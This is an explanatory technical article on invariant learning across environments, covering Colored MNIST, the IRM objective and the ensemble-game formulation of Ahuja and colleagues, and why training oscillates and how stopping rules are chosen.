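# Training instability and stopping criteria in invariant learning across environments

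## What is invariant learning, and why does it matter when training stops?

Invariant learning is a machine learning approach that trains a model on data from several sources and tries to make it rely only on patterns that hold in all of them. The aim is a model that still works somewhere new, such as a hospital that supplied none of the training scans. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) formulated the idea in the way that the work below either builds on or disputes.

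Their motivating example is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. A network can get a low training error by labeling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. The difference between the two percentages suggests that the background is unreliable, since the link between cows and grass varies by country while the shape of a cow does not. People usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which hides this difference from the network.

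An *environment* is a source of training data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one country's photographs or one colouring scheme. An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a *spurious feature* has a relation to the label that changes between environments. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the data without distinguishing between the two kinds of feature.

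For a predictor $f$, write $R^e(f)$ for its risk in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss on data from $e$. Arjovsky and colleagues would like to minimise the worst case,

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every environment the model might meet, including those from which nobody has data. OOD stands for out-of-distribution. The set needs some limits: as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out, the objective becomes impossible once the set includes environments with arbitrary labels. Experimenters usually settle for something more modest. They keep one environment out of training and report the model's accuracy there, which is its *OOD accuracy*.

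### Colored MNIST

Much of the evidence on how invariant training behaves comes from one artificial task. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, by grouping the digits into two classes and adding a misleading colour.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
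3. Choose a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colour with probability $p^e$. The value of $p^e$ is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.

Shape is the invariant feature here. A model that recognised every digit perfectly would still be wrong on the quarter of images whose label was flipped, so it would score 75% in every environment. Colour is the spurious feature. A model that used only colour would score 80% and 90% in the two training environments (85% on average, since they are the same size) but 10% at test.

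The most accurate rule for the training distribution is to follow the colour and ignore the shape. Using both features can't improve accuracy. The label has only two values, so when shape and colour point to different labels, exactly one of them is right. Over the pooled training data, the chance that colour is right and shape wrong is 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, while the chance that shape is right and colour wrong is 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. When they disagree, colour is therefore nearly twice as likely to be right. Colour is also more likely to be right within each training environment (0.200 against 0.150 where colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time, and 0.225 against 0.075 where it disagrees 10% of the time).

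| Rule | Training, 20% disagreement | Training, 10% disagreement | Training average | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour alone | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Best training rule from both | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

Shape still affects how confident a model should be, but not which label it should predict. When shape and colour agree, the label they share is correct about 94% of the time. When they disagree, colour is correct about 65% of the time.

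(A model that read the colours backwards would score 90% at test, better than shape. Nothing in the training data points to that rule, so nobody counts it as a fair target. The target is 75% everywhere.)

Real networks come close to these figures. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) reports that ERM got 84.9% in training and 10.5% at test, almost exactly the colour-only numbers. Arjovsky and colleagues got 87.4% and 17.1%. Their training figure is above the 85% ceiling, which applies to fresh data, so the network had presumably memorised some noisy labels. With the colour removed, their ERM network reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test. Their invariant method, with the colour left in, reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test (standard deviation 2.5 points over ten runs).

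This works only if the two training environments have different values of $p^e$. If both values were 0.15, colour would have the same relation to the label in all the training data, and no method could tell from that data that colour is the unstable feature.

### The problem that IRM poses

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) is the search for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues write it as a constrained problem:

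$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the representation, a function that turns the raw input (such as pixels) into features. The classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction, and $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$. $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, $\bar{w}$ is any alternative classifier, and $\arg\min$ gives the set of classifiers with the lowest risk. Minimizing the sum favors good predictions, and the constraint requires that, with the features held fixed, no other classifier has lower risk than $w$ in any single environment.

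Colored MNIST is an example, with the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label) as the risk. If $\Phi$ outputs only the colour, the best classifier puts 80% on the colour's label in one training environment and 90% in the other. No single $w$ can do both, so the constraint fails. If $\Phi$ outputs only the shape, the best classifier puts 75% on the shape's label in both environments, so the constraint holds. It also holds if $\Phi$ outputs a constant, since the best guess is then 50% everywhere. Minimising the sum excludes the constant because its average log loss is about 0.69, compared with about 0.56 for shape. The average for colour is about 0.42, so minimising the sum without the constraint would select colour over shape.

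Whether the constraint rules out colour depends on the loss. If the risk were the plain error rate, colour would satisfy the constraint, because "follow the colour" is the most accurate rule in both training environments. The environments differ in how much the classifier should rely on colour, and accuracy averaged over them does not measure that difference.

Solving the problem directly is hard because it has two levels. Checking the constraint for a single candidate $\Phi$ requires training a classifier to its optimum in each environment, and even a small change to $\Phi$ makes those solutions out of date. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimizing the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier fails even in a linear regression with two variables. As the representation gives less weight to the spurious variable, the best classifier compensates with a larger weight on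 it, so the distance jumps at the point where the representation becomes invariant. Worse, the distance shrinks towards zero as the representation gives the spurious variable more weight.

There are two practical ways around this. IRMv1, which Arjovsky and colleagues used in their experiments, replaces the constraint with a penalty that grows when rescaling the model's output would lower the risk in some environment. The other method, from Ahuja and colleagues, is a game in which each environment controls one classifier and all environments predict with the average. The aim of training is to reach a point where changing any one environment's classifier alone would not lower that environment's risk.

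In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a significant gap between IRMv1 and the full IRM problem. Because of this gap, IRMv1 can do worse than ERM in new environments, even on very simple tasks. A bad result from an IRMv1 run may therefore be due to the stopping point or to the objective itself.

### Why held-out accuracy misleads

A *stopping rule* is a criterion for ending training or choosing which saved model to keep. The usual rule relies on held-out data. *PGrad* (2023), a paper on training for unseen domains, describes the popular setup of setting aside 20% of the data from each training environment and keeping the model with the highest accuracy on that held-out data. This is sound in ordinary machine learning because the held-out data resembles the data the model will be used on later.

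The usual rule of keeping the model with the highest held-out accuracy fails on Colored MNIST. If a run passes through a shape-based model and later arrives at a colour-based one, held-out accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, so the rule selects the later model, even though OOD accuracy falls from 75% to 10%. Collecting more held-out data would only make the wrong choice more certain, because the error doesn't come from sampling noise. Held-out log loss also favours the colour-based model (0.42 against 0.56 for shape, as above).

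This also happens in practice. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports saved models that have high accuracy on held-out data from the training environments but do badly at test time, and attributes much of this failure to the spurious correlation in the held-out data.

The most systematic recent results come from text data. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) built nine tasks similar to Colored MNIST, using three datasets and three ways of producing a spurious feature. In one task, they inserted words into Amazon book reviews; the words matched the label 70% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and never at test. ERM scored 81.4% on held-out data from the training environments and 11.7% at test, while IRMv1 scored 75.8% and 67.2%. Across all nine tasks, ERM was ahead on held-out data by 2.2 to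 11.7 points and IRMv1 was ahead at test by 6.9 to 58.1 points, so choosing between them by held-out accuracy would have selected the model with lower test accuracy every time.

I̶t would be a mistake to read this as a law, though.

Grunenwald and colleagues completely reversed the spurious feature in those test sets, which is a very harsh test. They also inserted actors' names into film reviews as a spurious feature, and tested on a mixture of unaltered reviews, reviews with a helpful name and reviews with a misleading one. There ERM beat a strongly penalised IRMv1 on both held-out data (75.5% to 73.3%) and the pooled test data (73.9% to 70.4%). IRMv1 was ahead only on the reviews with misleading names (67.1% to 57.4%). So held-out accuracy is misleading to the extent that the spurious feature points to the wrong label at test time, and nobody can tell from the training data alone whether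 it will.

Choosing the model by its test accuracy would avoid the problem, but it requires data that is assumed to be unavailable. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) concludes that a method for generalising to new environments is incomplete without a strategy for choosing the model. It also compares methods on seven datasets under common conditions, and finds that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art across them. Some of the reported advantage of more elaborate methods may therefore have come from how researchers chose their models.

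### Swinging, trapping and loss of invariance

The stopping rule matters because three difficulties can keep training from settling on the invariant solution and staying there. Without them, one could train for a long time, and a poor stopping rule would do little harm.

In the ensemble game, Ahuja and colleagues saw training accuracy climb and then oscillate as the combined classifier moved back and forth between a strong correlation with colour and almost none. Two runs that stop a few steps apart can therefore yield very different models. In *FL Games*, Gupta, Havaei and colleagues (2022) adapted the game to data spread over many devices, and they say these oscillations make it hard to define a valid stopping criterion.

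Training can also get stuck. Arjovsky and colleagues note that even for linear models, the predictors that satisfy their invariance conditions form several disconnected sets, one of which contains the useless predictor that always outputs zero. The penalised problem is non-convex, and the result of a run depends on its starting point. A model that has learned to rely on colour may keep doing so however long training continues.

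Long training can also make a model lose invariance. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) returns to the cows and camels example and hypothesises that networks trained to zero error quickly learn a simple pattern that covers most examples, then memorise the exceptions. On Colored MNIST, that would mean learning the colour rule for 85% of the training images and memorising the other 15%. Such a model would have almost no loss in either training environment, so no other classifier could do noticeably better in either one. It would therefore nearly satisfy the IRM constraint on the training sample while still relying on colour.

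## How can invariance be written as a game between environments?

In the ensemble game of Ahuja and colleagues, a solution must leave no environment able to lower its risk by changing only its own classifier. For a large class of models, this condition has exactly the same solutions as the IRM constraint, although it looks weaker.

### The ensemble game

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each that may depend on everybody's actions. The ensemble game has one player per training environment. ("Player" is shorthand for an optimiser that adjusts one classifier using one environment's data.)

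Play starts from a representation $\Phi$ that all the players share. Player $e$ picks a classifier $w^e$ from a class $\mathcal{H}_w$, such as all linear functions. The combined classifier is the average

$$w^{av} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}|} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} w^q,$$

where $|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}|$ is the number of training environments. The averaging applies to scores, not to final decisions: each classifier gives every class a score, and the average scores then go through a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Player $e$'s payoff is $-R^e(w^{av} \circ \Phi)$, so it controls one share of the classifier but its payoff depends on the whole.

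A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Here that means

$$R^e\!\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}|}\Big[w^e + \sum_{q \neq e} w^q\Big] \circ \Phi\right) \le R^e\!\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}|}\Big[\bar{w}^e + \sum_{q \neq e} w^q\Big] \circ \Phi\right)$$

for every environment $e$ and every alternative $\bar{w}^e$ in $\mathcal{H}_w$. The full problem is to minimise the summed risk $\sum_e R^e(w^{av} \circ \Phi)$ over representations and classifiers that satisfy these inequalities.

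In Colored MNIST, $\Phi$ might output only the shape. With two classes, only the difference between their scores matters, and under the log loss the best difference is the logarithm of the odds. Shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the best difference is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in favour of the shape's label. Any two classifiers whose differences average 1.10 therefore form an equilibrium. The players might both choose 1.10, or one might choose 5.00 and the other −2.80. The classifier with −2.80 would, on its own, predict the opposite of what the shape indicates, but the combined classifier is the same in both cases.

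So an equilibrium determines only the average of the classifiers, not each individual classifier. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) treats this as a limitation when the goal is a single invariant predictor instead of an ensemble, and reformulates the game as a two-level problem with a consensus constraint on the classifiers.

Any invariance has to come from the equilibrium condition, because sharing a classifier across environments is not enough: ERM does that too. In their preprint, Ahuja and colleagues list automatically enforcing invariance as an advantage of the ensemble. In the published version, they claim only, and accurately, that the ensemble makes all environments use the same classifier.

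### Theorem 1: equilibria are invariant predictors

Theorem 1 needs one assumption, which Ahuja and colleagues call affine closure. The set $\mathcal{H}_w$ must contain the sum of any two of its classifiers and every multiple of each one. Under this assumption, the ensemble game and the IRM constraint have the same solutions. A combined classifier $w^{av}$ on top of $\Phi$ comes from a Nash equilibrium if and only if it is optimal in every training environment given $\Phi$.

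The proof is short, and each half is an argument by contradiction.

1. Suppose $w$ is optimal in every environment given $\Phi$. Write it as an average of classifiers in any way at all, for instance by giving every player $w$ itself.
2. Suppose player $e$ could now gain by switching to some $\bar{w}^e$. The new average would be a classifier $w'$ with lower risk than $w$ in environment $e$. Closure puts $w'$ in $\mathcal{H}_w$, so $w$ was not optimal there after all. Every invariant predictor is therefore an equilibrium.
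3. For the converse, start from an equilibrium with average $w^{av}$, and suppose some $w'$ in $\mathcal{H}_w$ has lower risk in environment $e$.
4. Let player $e$ choose
$$\tilde{w}^e = |\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}|\, w' - \sum_{q \neq e} w^q.$$
Closure puts this in $\mathcal{H}_w$ as well. Add the other players' classifiers and divide by $|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}|$, and the new average is exactly $w'$.
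5. Player $e$ has gained by changing only its own classifier, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Every equilibrium is therefore an invariant predictor.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, in which any one player can cancel the others' contributions and set the average to any value. In the shape example, if the other player's score is 5.00 and the best average for this player is 1.10, it chooses 2 × 1.10 − 5.00 = −2.80. Since every player can do this, the game can be at equilibrium only if the same average is best for all of them.

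The argument does not assume convexity, linearity or a particular loss. This is an advantage over IRMv1, whose penalty comes from a fixed linear classifier, and *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) credits the game with removing that restriction. Because of the equivalence, a guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models also applies to the game. If the input has $n$ dimensions and $\Phi$ keeps $r$ of them, a predictor that is invariant across roughly $n - r + n/r$ sufficiently varied training environments is invariant across all environments. For $n = 100$ and $r = 50$ that is about 52 environments, so the guarantee is of little use when only two are available.

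The theorem's closure condition holds for linear functions and kernel classifiers, but generally not for networks of a fixed size, because adding two such networks gives one that is twice as wide. Ahuja and colleagues extend the result to networks of arbitrary depth with ReLU units (a standard kind of artificial neuron). They argue that these networks can approximate the functions the proof needs as closely as one likes, and that with a loss like the log loss, nearby functions have nearby risks. But their experiments used classifiers with two hidden layers of 390 units each, plus a penalty on large weights. In practice the equivalence is approximate, because such a network may be unable to represent the response in step 4, or the response may incur a large weight penalty.

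The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and it doesn't provide a way to reach one. If no classifier is optimal in every environment given $\Phi$, the game on that $\Phi$ has no equilibrium, and the theorem holds because both sets of solutions are empty.

### The training algorithm

Ahuja and colleagues look for an equilibrium using *best response dynamics*, in which players take turns improving their own classifiers against the others' current ones. The method has two variants. F-IRM fixes the representation to the raw input, so that $\Phi(x) = x$ and each classifier receives the whole image. V-IRM learns the representation along with the classifiers. The published version of the paper gives the following procedure.

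1. Initialise every $w^e$, and $\Phi$, at random.
2. In F-IRM, set $\Phi$ to the identity. In V-IRM, take one step of stochastic gradient descent on $\Phi$ to lower the summed risk $\sum_e R^e(w^{av} \circ \Phi)$, with the classifiers held constant.
3. Go through the environments in order. For environment $e$, take one gradient step on $w^e$ to lower $R^e(w^{av} \circ \Phi)$, with $\Phi$ and the other classifiers held constant.
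4. Recompute the average $w^{av}$ before the next environment takes its turn.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $K$ rounds, where $K$ is a setting chosen in advance.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the number of rounds has reached a preset maximum.

With two environments, F-IRM alternates between two classifiers. V-IRM in the experiments had a cycle of three: first environment, second environment, representation.

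Step 4 is slightly different in the preprint, where the pseudocode recomputes the average only after all the environments have moved. In effect, they move simultaneously, each against a slightly outdated average. The published order matches the description in words, in which the environments take turns.

A best response would minimise player $e$'s risk completely, whereas a single gradient step only moves towards that minimum. On any given image, the two classifiers would receive the same correction to their scores, proportional to the gap between the true label and the probability that the combined classifier gives. The players differ only in which images they train on. If colour agrees with the label more often in one environment than in the other, that difference makes their classifiers diverge.

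Ahuja and colleagues don't claim that this procedure, best response dynamics, converges. They chose it because it is popular and intuitive, and they write that no known technique is guaranteed to compute an equilibrium for games of this kind. They compare it to the training of generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake data and another is trained to detect it. That training also follows approximate best responses, and nobody had shown that it reaches an equilibrium either. In a follow-up paper, *Linear Regression Games*, three of the four authors (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) say outright that the earlier algorithm has no guarantee of converging to the equilibria of the ensemble game.

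Theorem 1 describes the equilibrium where training should end, and a direct test for reaching it would be to check whether any player can still lower its own risk. The pseudocode has no such test, only a maximum number of rounds. The accompanying text also suggests stopping at a desired training accuracy, but a model can reach a given accuracy while still far from an equilibrium.

### Theorem 2: what fixing the representation assumes

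Unlike IRM, F-IRM doesn't search for a representation. Ahuja and colleagues justify this with Theorem 2 (Theorem 3 in the published version, which adds a result on linear models before it).

The theorem assumes that every representation is invertible, differentiable and Lipschitz continuous (small changes in the input cause only proportionally small changes in the output). It also assumes that $\mathcal{H}_w$ contains every function whose $p$-th power has a finite integral. If at least one invariant predictor exists in this class, then the set of invariant predictors from all these representations together is the same as the set from the identity alone, and the same as the set of equilibria of the game played on the raw input.

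The reason is that an invertible representation $\Phi$ does not change which predictions are achievable. For any classifier $w'$ of the raw input, the classifier $w' \circ \Phi^{-1}$ placed on top of $\Phi$ recovers the input and then applies $w'$, so it makes the same predictions. Conversely, any classifier placed on top of $\Phi$ is also a function of the raw input. One can therefore skip $\Phi$ and classify the raw input directly.

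But IRM usually obtains invariance by discarding part of the input. In the linear setting that Arjovsky and colleagues analyse, the representation must discard the spurious part and keep the rest. Such a representation has no inverse, so Theorem 2 does not cover it.

An invertible $\Phi$ can give an invariant predictor only if some classifier of the complete input, including spurious features, is optimal in every environment. That classifier also minimises the summed risk, since no classifier has a lower risk in any environment. Any other classifier that minimises the sum must match its risk in every environment. So wherever Theorem 2 is useful, ERM has the same solutions, given enough data and the same class of classifiers. In their follow-up, Ahuja and colleagues similarly say that, for linear regression, ERM, IRM and the game should all do well when the inputs include neither effects of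 the label nor variables that share a hidden cause with it.

The preprint's appendix argues that the game can recover the causal features from the raw input. It assumes that the label is a function of some causal features plus noise that is independent of those features. The derivation drops a term that multiplies the noise by a candidate predictor that takes the whole input. This is valid if the noise is unrelated to the whole input, but not if the input contains an effect of the label, because such an effect carries information about the noise.

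The most accurate predictor may not be invariant, as a regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows. A cause $X_1$ produces $Y$ with added noise, and $Y$ produces $X_2$ with added noise of variance 1. The noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best predictor from $X_1$ alone is $\hat{Y} = X_1$ in both environments, with mean squared errors of 10 and 20. Adding $X_2$ cuts the errors to about 0.91 and 0.95, but the best weight on $X_2$ is then 0.909 in the first environment and 0.952 in the second.

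### F-IRM on Colored MNIST

The same thing happens with images. Under the log loss, the optimal classifier outputs the true probability of each label given its input. In F-IRM the input includes both shape and colour, so we need the probability that the colour indicates the correct label, given the label that the shape indicates. For a model that recognises every digit, Bayes' rule gives the following values.

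| What the image shows | 20% colour disagreement | 10% colour disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour point to the same label | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| Shape and colour point to different labels | 57.1% | 75.0% |

A classifier of the full image has to output one probability for a given image, whichever environment the image came from. It cannot output both 57.1% and 75.0%. No classifier of the full image is therefore optimal in both environments, and by Theorem 1 the F-IRM game on these distributions has no Nash equilibrium. Theorem 2 isn't contradicted; it assumes that an invariant predictor exists, and here none does. (On a finite sample, a network that memorised every label could get round this, as described earlier.)

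The players disagree only about how much colour should contribute to the score. Shape contributes $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in both environments, but colour should contribute $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in the first and $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in the second. An exact best response by either player sets the average to the value that player prefers, so the other player can still gain by changing its own response.

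F-IRM nonetheless reached about 60% test accuracy, far above ERM. That accuracy can't have come from an equilibrium of this game, so it depends on when training stopped.

V-IRM has an advantage in theory, because its representation can drop colour, and the game on shape alone does have an equilibrium. But step 2 of the algorithm updates the representation only to lower the summed risk with the classifiers held constant, regardless of whether the players could reach an equilibrium on the new $\Phi$. Keeping colour allows a lower summed risk than dropping it, so this step can lead V-IRM to rely on colour, just as ERM does.

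### Theorem 3: bounded classifiers

Limiting how large the classifiers' weights can be can guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Theorem 3 of Ahuja and colleagues (Theorem 4 in the published version) assumes linear classifiers whose weight vectors lie in a closed, bounded, convex set with a non-empty interior, and a loss that is convex and continuous in the weights, such as the log loss or the squared loss. Under these assumptions, the game has a Nash equilibrium for any representation, invertible or not.

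The proof relies on Gérard Debreu's 1952 theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium if each player's actions form a closed, bounded, convex set and each player's payoff is continuous and is concave in that player's own action. The ensemble game meets these conditions. Each player's payoff is minus the risk, and the combined weights are a linear function of each player's weights, so if the risk is convex in the combined weights, the payoff is concave in each player's own weights.

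Such an equilibrium need not be invariant, however. Theorem 1 requires closure, which bounded weights break because doubling a weight can take it over the limit. The second half of Theorem 3 therefore adds a condition. If every player's weights at the equilibrium lie strictly inside the allowed set, the combined classifier is an invariant predictor among linear models. This holds because, for a convex risk, a minimum strictly inside the bounds is also a minimum over all weights, so one can remove the bounds and use Theorem 1.

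Colored MNIST with a colour-only representation gives an example of an equilibrium at the boundary. Each player chooses one weight between −5 and 5, and the average weight is the score in favour of the colour's label. The first player's loss is lowest at an average of 1.39, and the second's at 2.20. At the equilibrium, the first player's weight is −2.23 and the second's is at its limit of 5, which gives an average of 1.39. The second player would need a weight of about 6.62 to raise the average to 2.20. So this game has an equilibrium, but its combined classifier follows colour and would score 10% at test.

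Ahuja and colleagues leave open when the equilibrium lies inside the bounds and when it lies on the boundary. For neural networks with bounded weights, they prove only that an equilibrium exists if players may choose at random among networks according to a fixed probability distribution. One may not exist if each player must choose a single network. Theorem 1 does not cover the randomised equilibria, so their existence is not evidence of invariance.

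## Why does the game swing between features, and how did its authors decide when to stop?

F-IRM has no equilibrium on these data, and in practice it swings between features. Ahuja and colleagues show this on Colored Fashion MNIST, which replaces the digits in Colored MNIST with pictures of clothing and footwear but keeps the same label noise and colour probabilities. As a result, shape alone again gives 75% accuracy, and colour alone gives 85% in training.

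Training accuracy climbs at first and then alternates between about 88%, where the combined classifier's output correlates strongly with colour, and about 75%, where the correlation is near zero. The strong correlation is negative in the plots, which must come from how the colours were numbered, since a model that relied on colour in the wrong direction could not score 88%. Shape alone would give 75%. The 88% exceeds the 85% ceiling for fresh data, so the networks had probably memorised some noisy labels.

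Those plots come from runs in which each classifier took five gradient steps per turn, which makes the swings easier to see. The runs behind the published accuracies used one step per turn. Ahuja and colleagues report the same trends in both, but the 88% and 75% figures come from the five-step runs.

### Push and pull between the classifiers

Each correction to a classifier's scores depends on the gap between the true label and the combined classifier's probability. That gap is 0.05 if the combined classifier gives the right label a probability of 95%, and 0.95 if it gives it 5%. Confident mistakes therefore dominate each update, and the kind of image that produces them changes as the model swings between features.

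Ahuja and colleagues approximate each classifier's score as a shape part plus a colour part. The colour weight is $\gamma_1$ for the classifier trained where colour is wrong 20% of the time, and $\gamma_2$ for the one trained where it is wrong 10% of the time. A positive weight favours the label that the colour indicates. The cycle below starts from the high-accuracy state.

1. $\gamma_2$ is large and positive and outweighs $\gamma_1$, so the combined classifier follows colour. Its errors come from images whose colour is misleading.
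2. Classifier 1 takes its turn. Misleading colours make up a fifth of its data, and the errors on them push $\gamma_1$ down. The combined classifier now depends much less on colour, and training accuracy drops.
3. The errors now include many images that colour would have got right. Classifier 2 takes its turn, and its environment has more of these images, so the errors push $\gamma_2$ up.
4. The combined classifier follows colour again, training accuracy recovers, and the cycle repeats.

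In the plots, the two classifiers end up with opposite correlations with colour.

The swings are weak early in training because the two classifiers' colour weights are at first corrected in the same direction. If shape is ignored and $p$ is the probability that the combined classifier gives to the colour's label, the average correction to the colour weight is $0.8 - p$ in the first environment and $0.9 - p$ in the second. An untrained model has $p = 0.5$, so the corrections are +0.30 and +0.40, and both classifiers learn to use colour. The corrections first take opposite signs when $p$ passes 0.8, and at $p = 0.85$ they are −0.05 and +0.05.

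Ahuja and colleagues give a similar explanation. At the start, colour helps the model classify many images, so classifier 2's updates have much more effect than classifier 1's. As the model learns to classify those images correctly, their effect shrinks, while classifier 1 keeps adding weight against colour.

This explains the direction of each push but not its size. Suppose each player made an exact best response, with the shape weight already at its ideal value of 1.10. Classifier 1 would set the average colour weight to 1.39 and classifier 2 would set it to 2.20, for the reasons given earlier. Starting from zero, the first six turns would be:

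| Turn | $\gamma_1$ | $\gamma_2$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 2.77 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| Classifier 2 | 2.77 | 1.62 | 2.20 |
| Classifier 1 | 1.15 | 1.62 | 1.39 |
| Classifier 2 | 1.15 | 3.24 | 2.20 |
| Classifier 1 | −0.47 | 3.24 | 1.39 |
| Classifier 2 | −0.47 | 4.87 | 2.20 |

The individual weights drift apart without limit and soon have opposite signs, as in the plots. But their average never falls below 1.39, which is more than shape contributes, so colour would determine the predicted label on every turn. Accuracy would stay at 85% in training and 10% at test, and only the model's confidence would swing.

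Classifier 1 has to overshoot its own optimum to reach a state with almost no dependence on colour. Gradient steps can overshoot, particularly with Adam, the optimiser used here, because its steps don't shrink in proportion to the gradient. On this account, the useful low-colour state is a side effect of inexact training.

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues fits this. They let each player in F-IRM work through more of its own data before the next player moved, which brings each turn closer to an exact best response. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy fell as the turns got longer. When each turn used all of a player's data, training accuracy stopped swinging.

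### The stopping rule

If the model passes through a low-colour state again and again, one can try to stop there. Ahuja and colleagues end a run when it meets two conditions:

1. The run has completed a minimum number of steps, equal to the size of the training data divided by the batch size. For 60,000 images in batches of 256, that is about 234 steps.
2. Training accuracy has fallen below a threshold, which they choose by looking at the accuracy plot.

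The minimum gives the oscillations time to become stable, and the threshold is meant to stop training while the model is in its low-accuracy state. The number of steps therefore varies from run to run. The paper doesn't state the thresholds. To check that stopping later would also work, Ahuja and colleagues trained V-IRM for much longer on Colored Desprites, a version of the task with circles and squares. The oscillations persisted, and the model kept returning to the state in which it relied little on colour.

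FL Games, Gupta and colleagues' version of the game, uses the same threshold rule but changes the warm-up period. The warm-up is still one pass through the data when the representation is learned, but it is $N$ rounds when the representation is fixed, where $N$ is the number of training environments. With a fixed representation and two environments, the warm-up ends as soon as the second player has moved once.

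Two moves can't show that an oscillation is stable. An untrained two-class model scores about 50%, below any sensible threshold, so the stopping rule must require the score to fall below the threshold after being above it. Otherwise, every run would end immediately. With a fixed representation on Colored Fashion MNIST, however, the basic method took 158 rounds on average to reach what Gupta and colleagues call equilibrium. They don't describe a test for equilibrium, so 158 may just be the average number of rounds before the threshold ended a run.

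The rule needs only training data, which is an advantage over choosing a model by its test accuracy. But someone has to know which of the two states is the good one, because stopping at low training accuracy makes sense only if the spurious feature is more predictive than the invariant one.

Colored MNIST can be changed so that colour is wrong 40% of the time in one training environment and 30% in the other, while label noise stays at 25% and colour is still wrong 90% of the time at test.

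| Rule | Training, 40% disagreement | Training, 30% disagreement | Training average | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour alone | 60% | 70% | 65% | 10% |

Now the colour-based model has the lower training accuracy. If training swung between the shape-based and colour-based models and the threshold were 70%, the stopping rule would choose the colour-based model, which scores 10% at test. ERM would score 75% at test. When shape and colour disagree, shape is right more often (0.2625 against 0.1625 of all images), so the most accurate predictor on the training data follows shape.

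The game might not swing that far in this case. Exact responses would set the average colour weight to 0.41 and 0.85, both below shape's 1.10, so the model would follow shape throughout unless a step overshot. Training accuracy would then never fall below the threshold, and the run would continue to its maximum length. In a real dataset, researchers may not know whether the spurious feature is the more predictive one, and an accuracy curve with two levels doesn't show which level belongs to which feature.

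### Results on the two coloured datasets

Ahuja and colleagues averaged ten runs of each method. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, with standard deviations. (They label IRMv1 simply as IRM.)

| Dataset and method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ERM | 84.9 ± 0.2 | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| Colored MNIST, F-IRM | 63.4 ± 1.1 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 64.1 | 59.4 |
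| Colored MNIST, V-IRM | 64.0 ± 1.0 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 67.0 | 47.1 |
| Colored MNIST, IRMv1 | 59.3 ± 4.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST, ERM | 83.2 ± 1.0 | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 95.3 | 14.4 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST, F-IRM | 62.3 ± 2.4 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 60.9 | 70.2 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST, V-IRM | 69.0 ± 1.0 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 68.7 | 70.4 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST, IRMv1 | 75.0 ± 0.3 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 79.0 | 52.6 |

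The last two columns follow from the first two. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on images whose colour indicates the correct label, and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. Colour is right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, so

$$\text{training accuracy} = 0.85a + 0.15b, \qquad \text{test accuracy} = 0.10a + 0.90b.$$

Solving the two equations gives the two unknowns. This assumes that the model treats training and test images alike, so memorisation would distort the values somewhat. A model that ignores colour has $a = b$. If it also recognises every shape, both are 75%.

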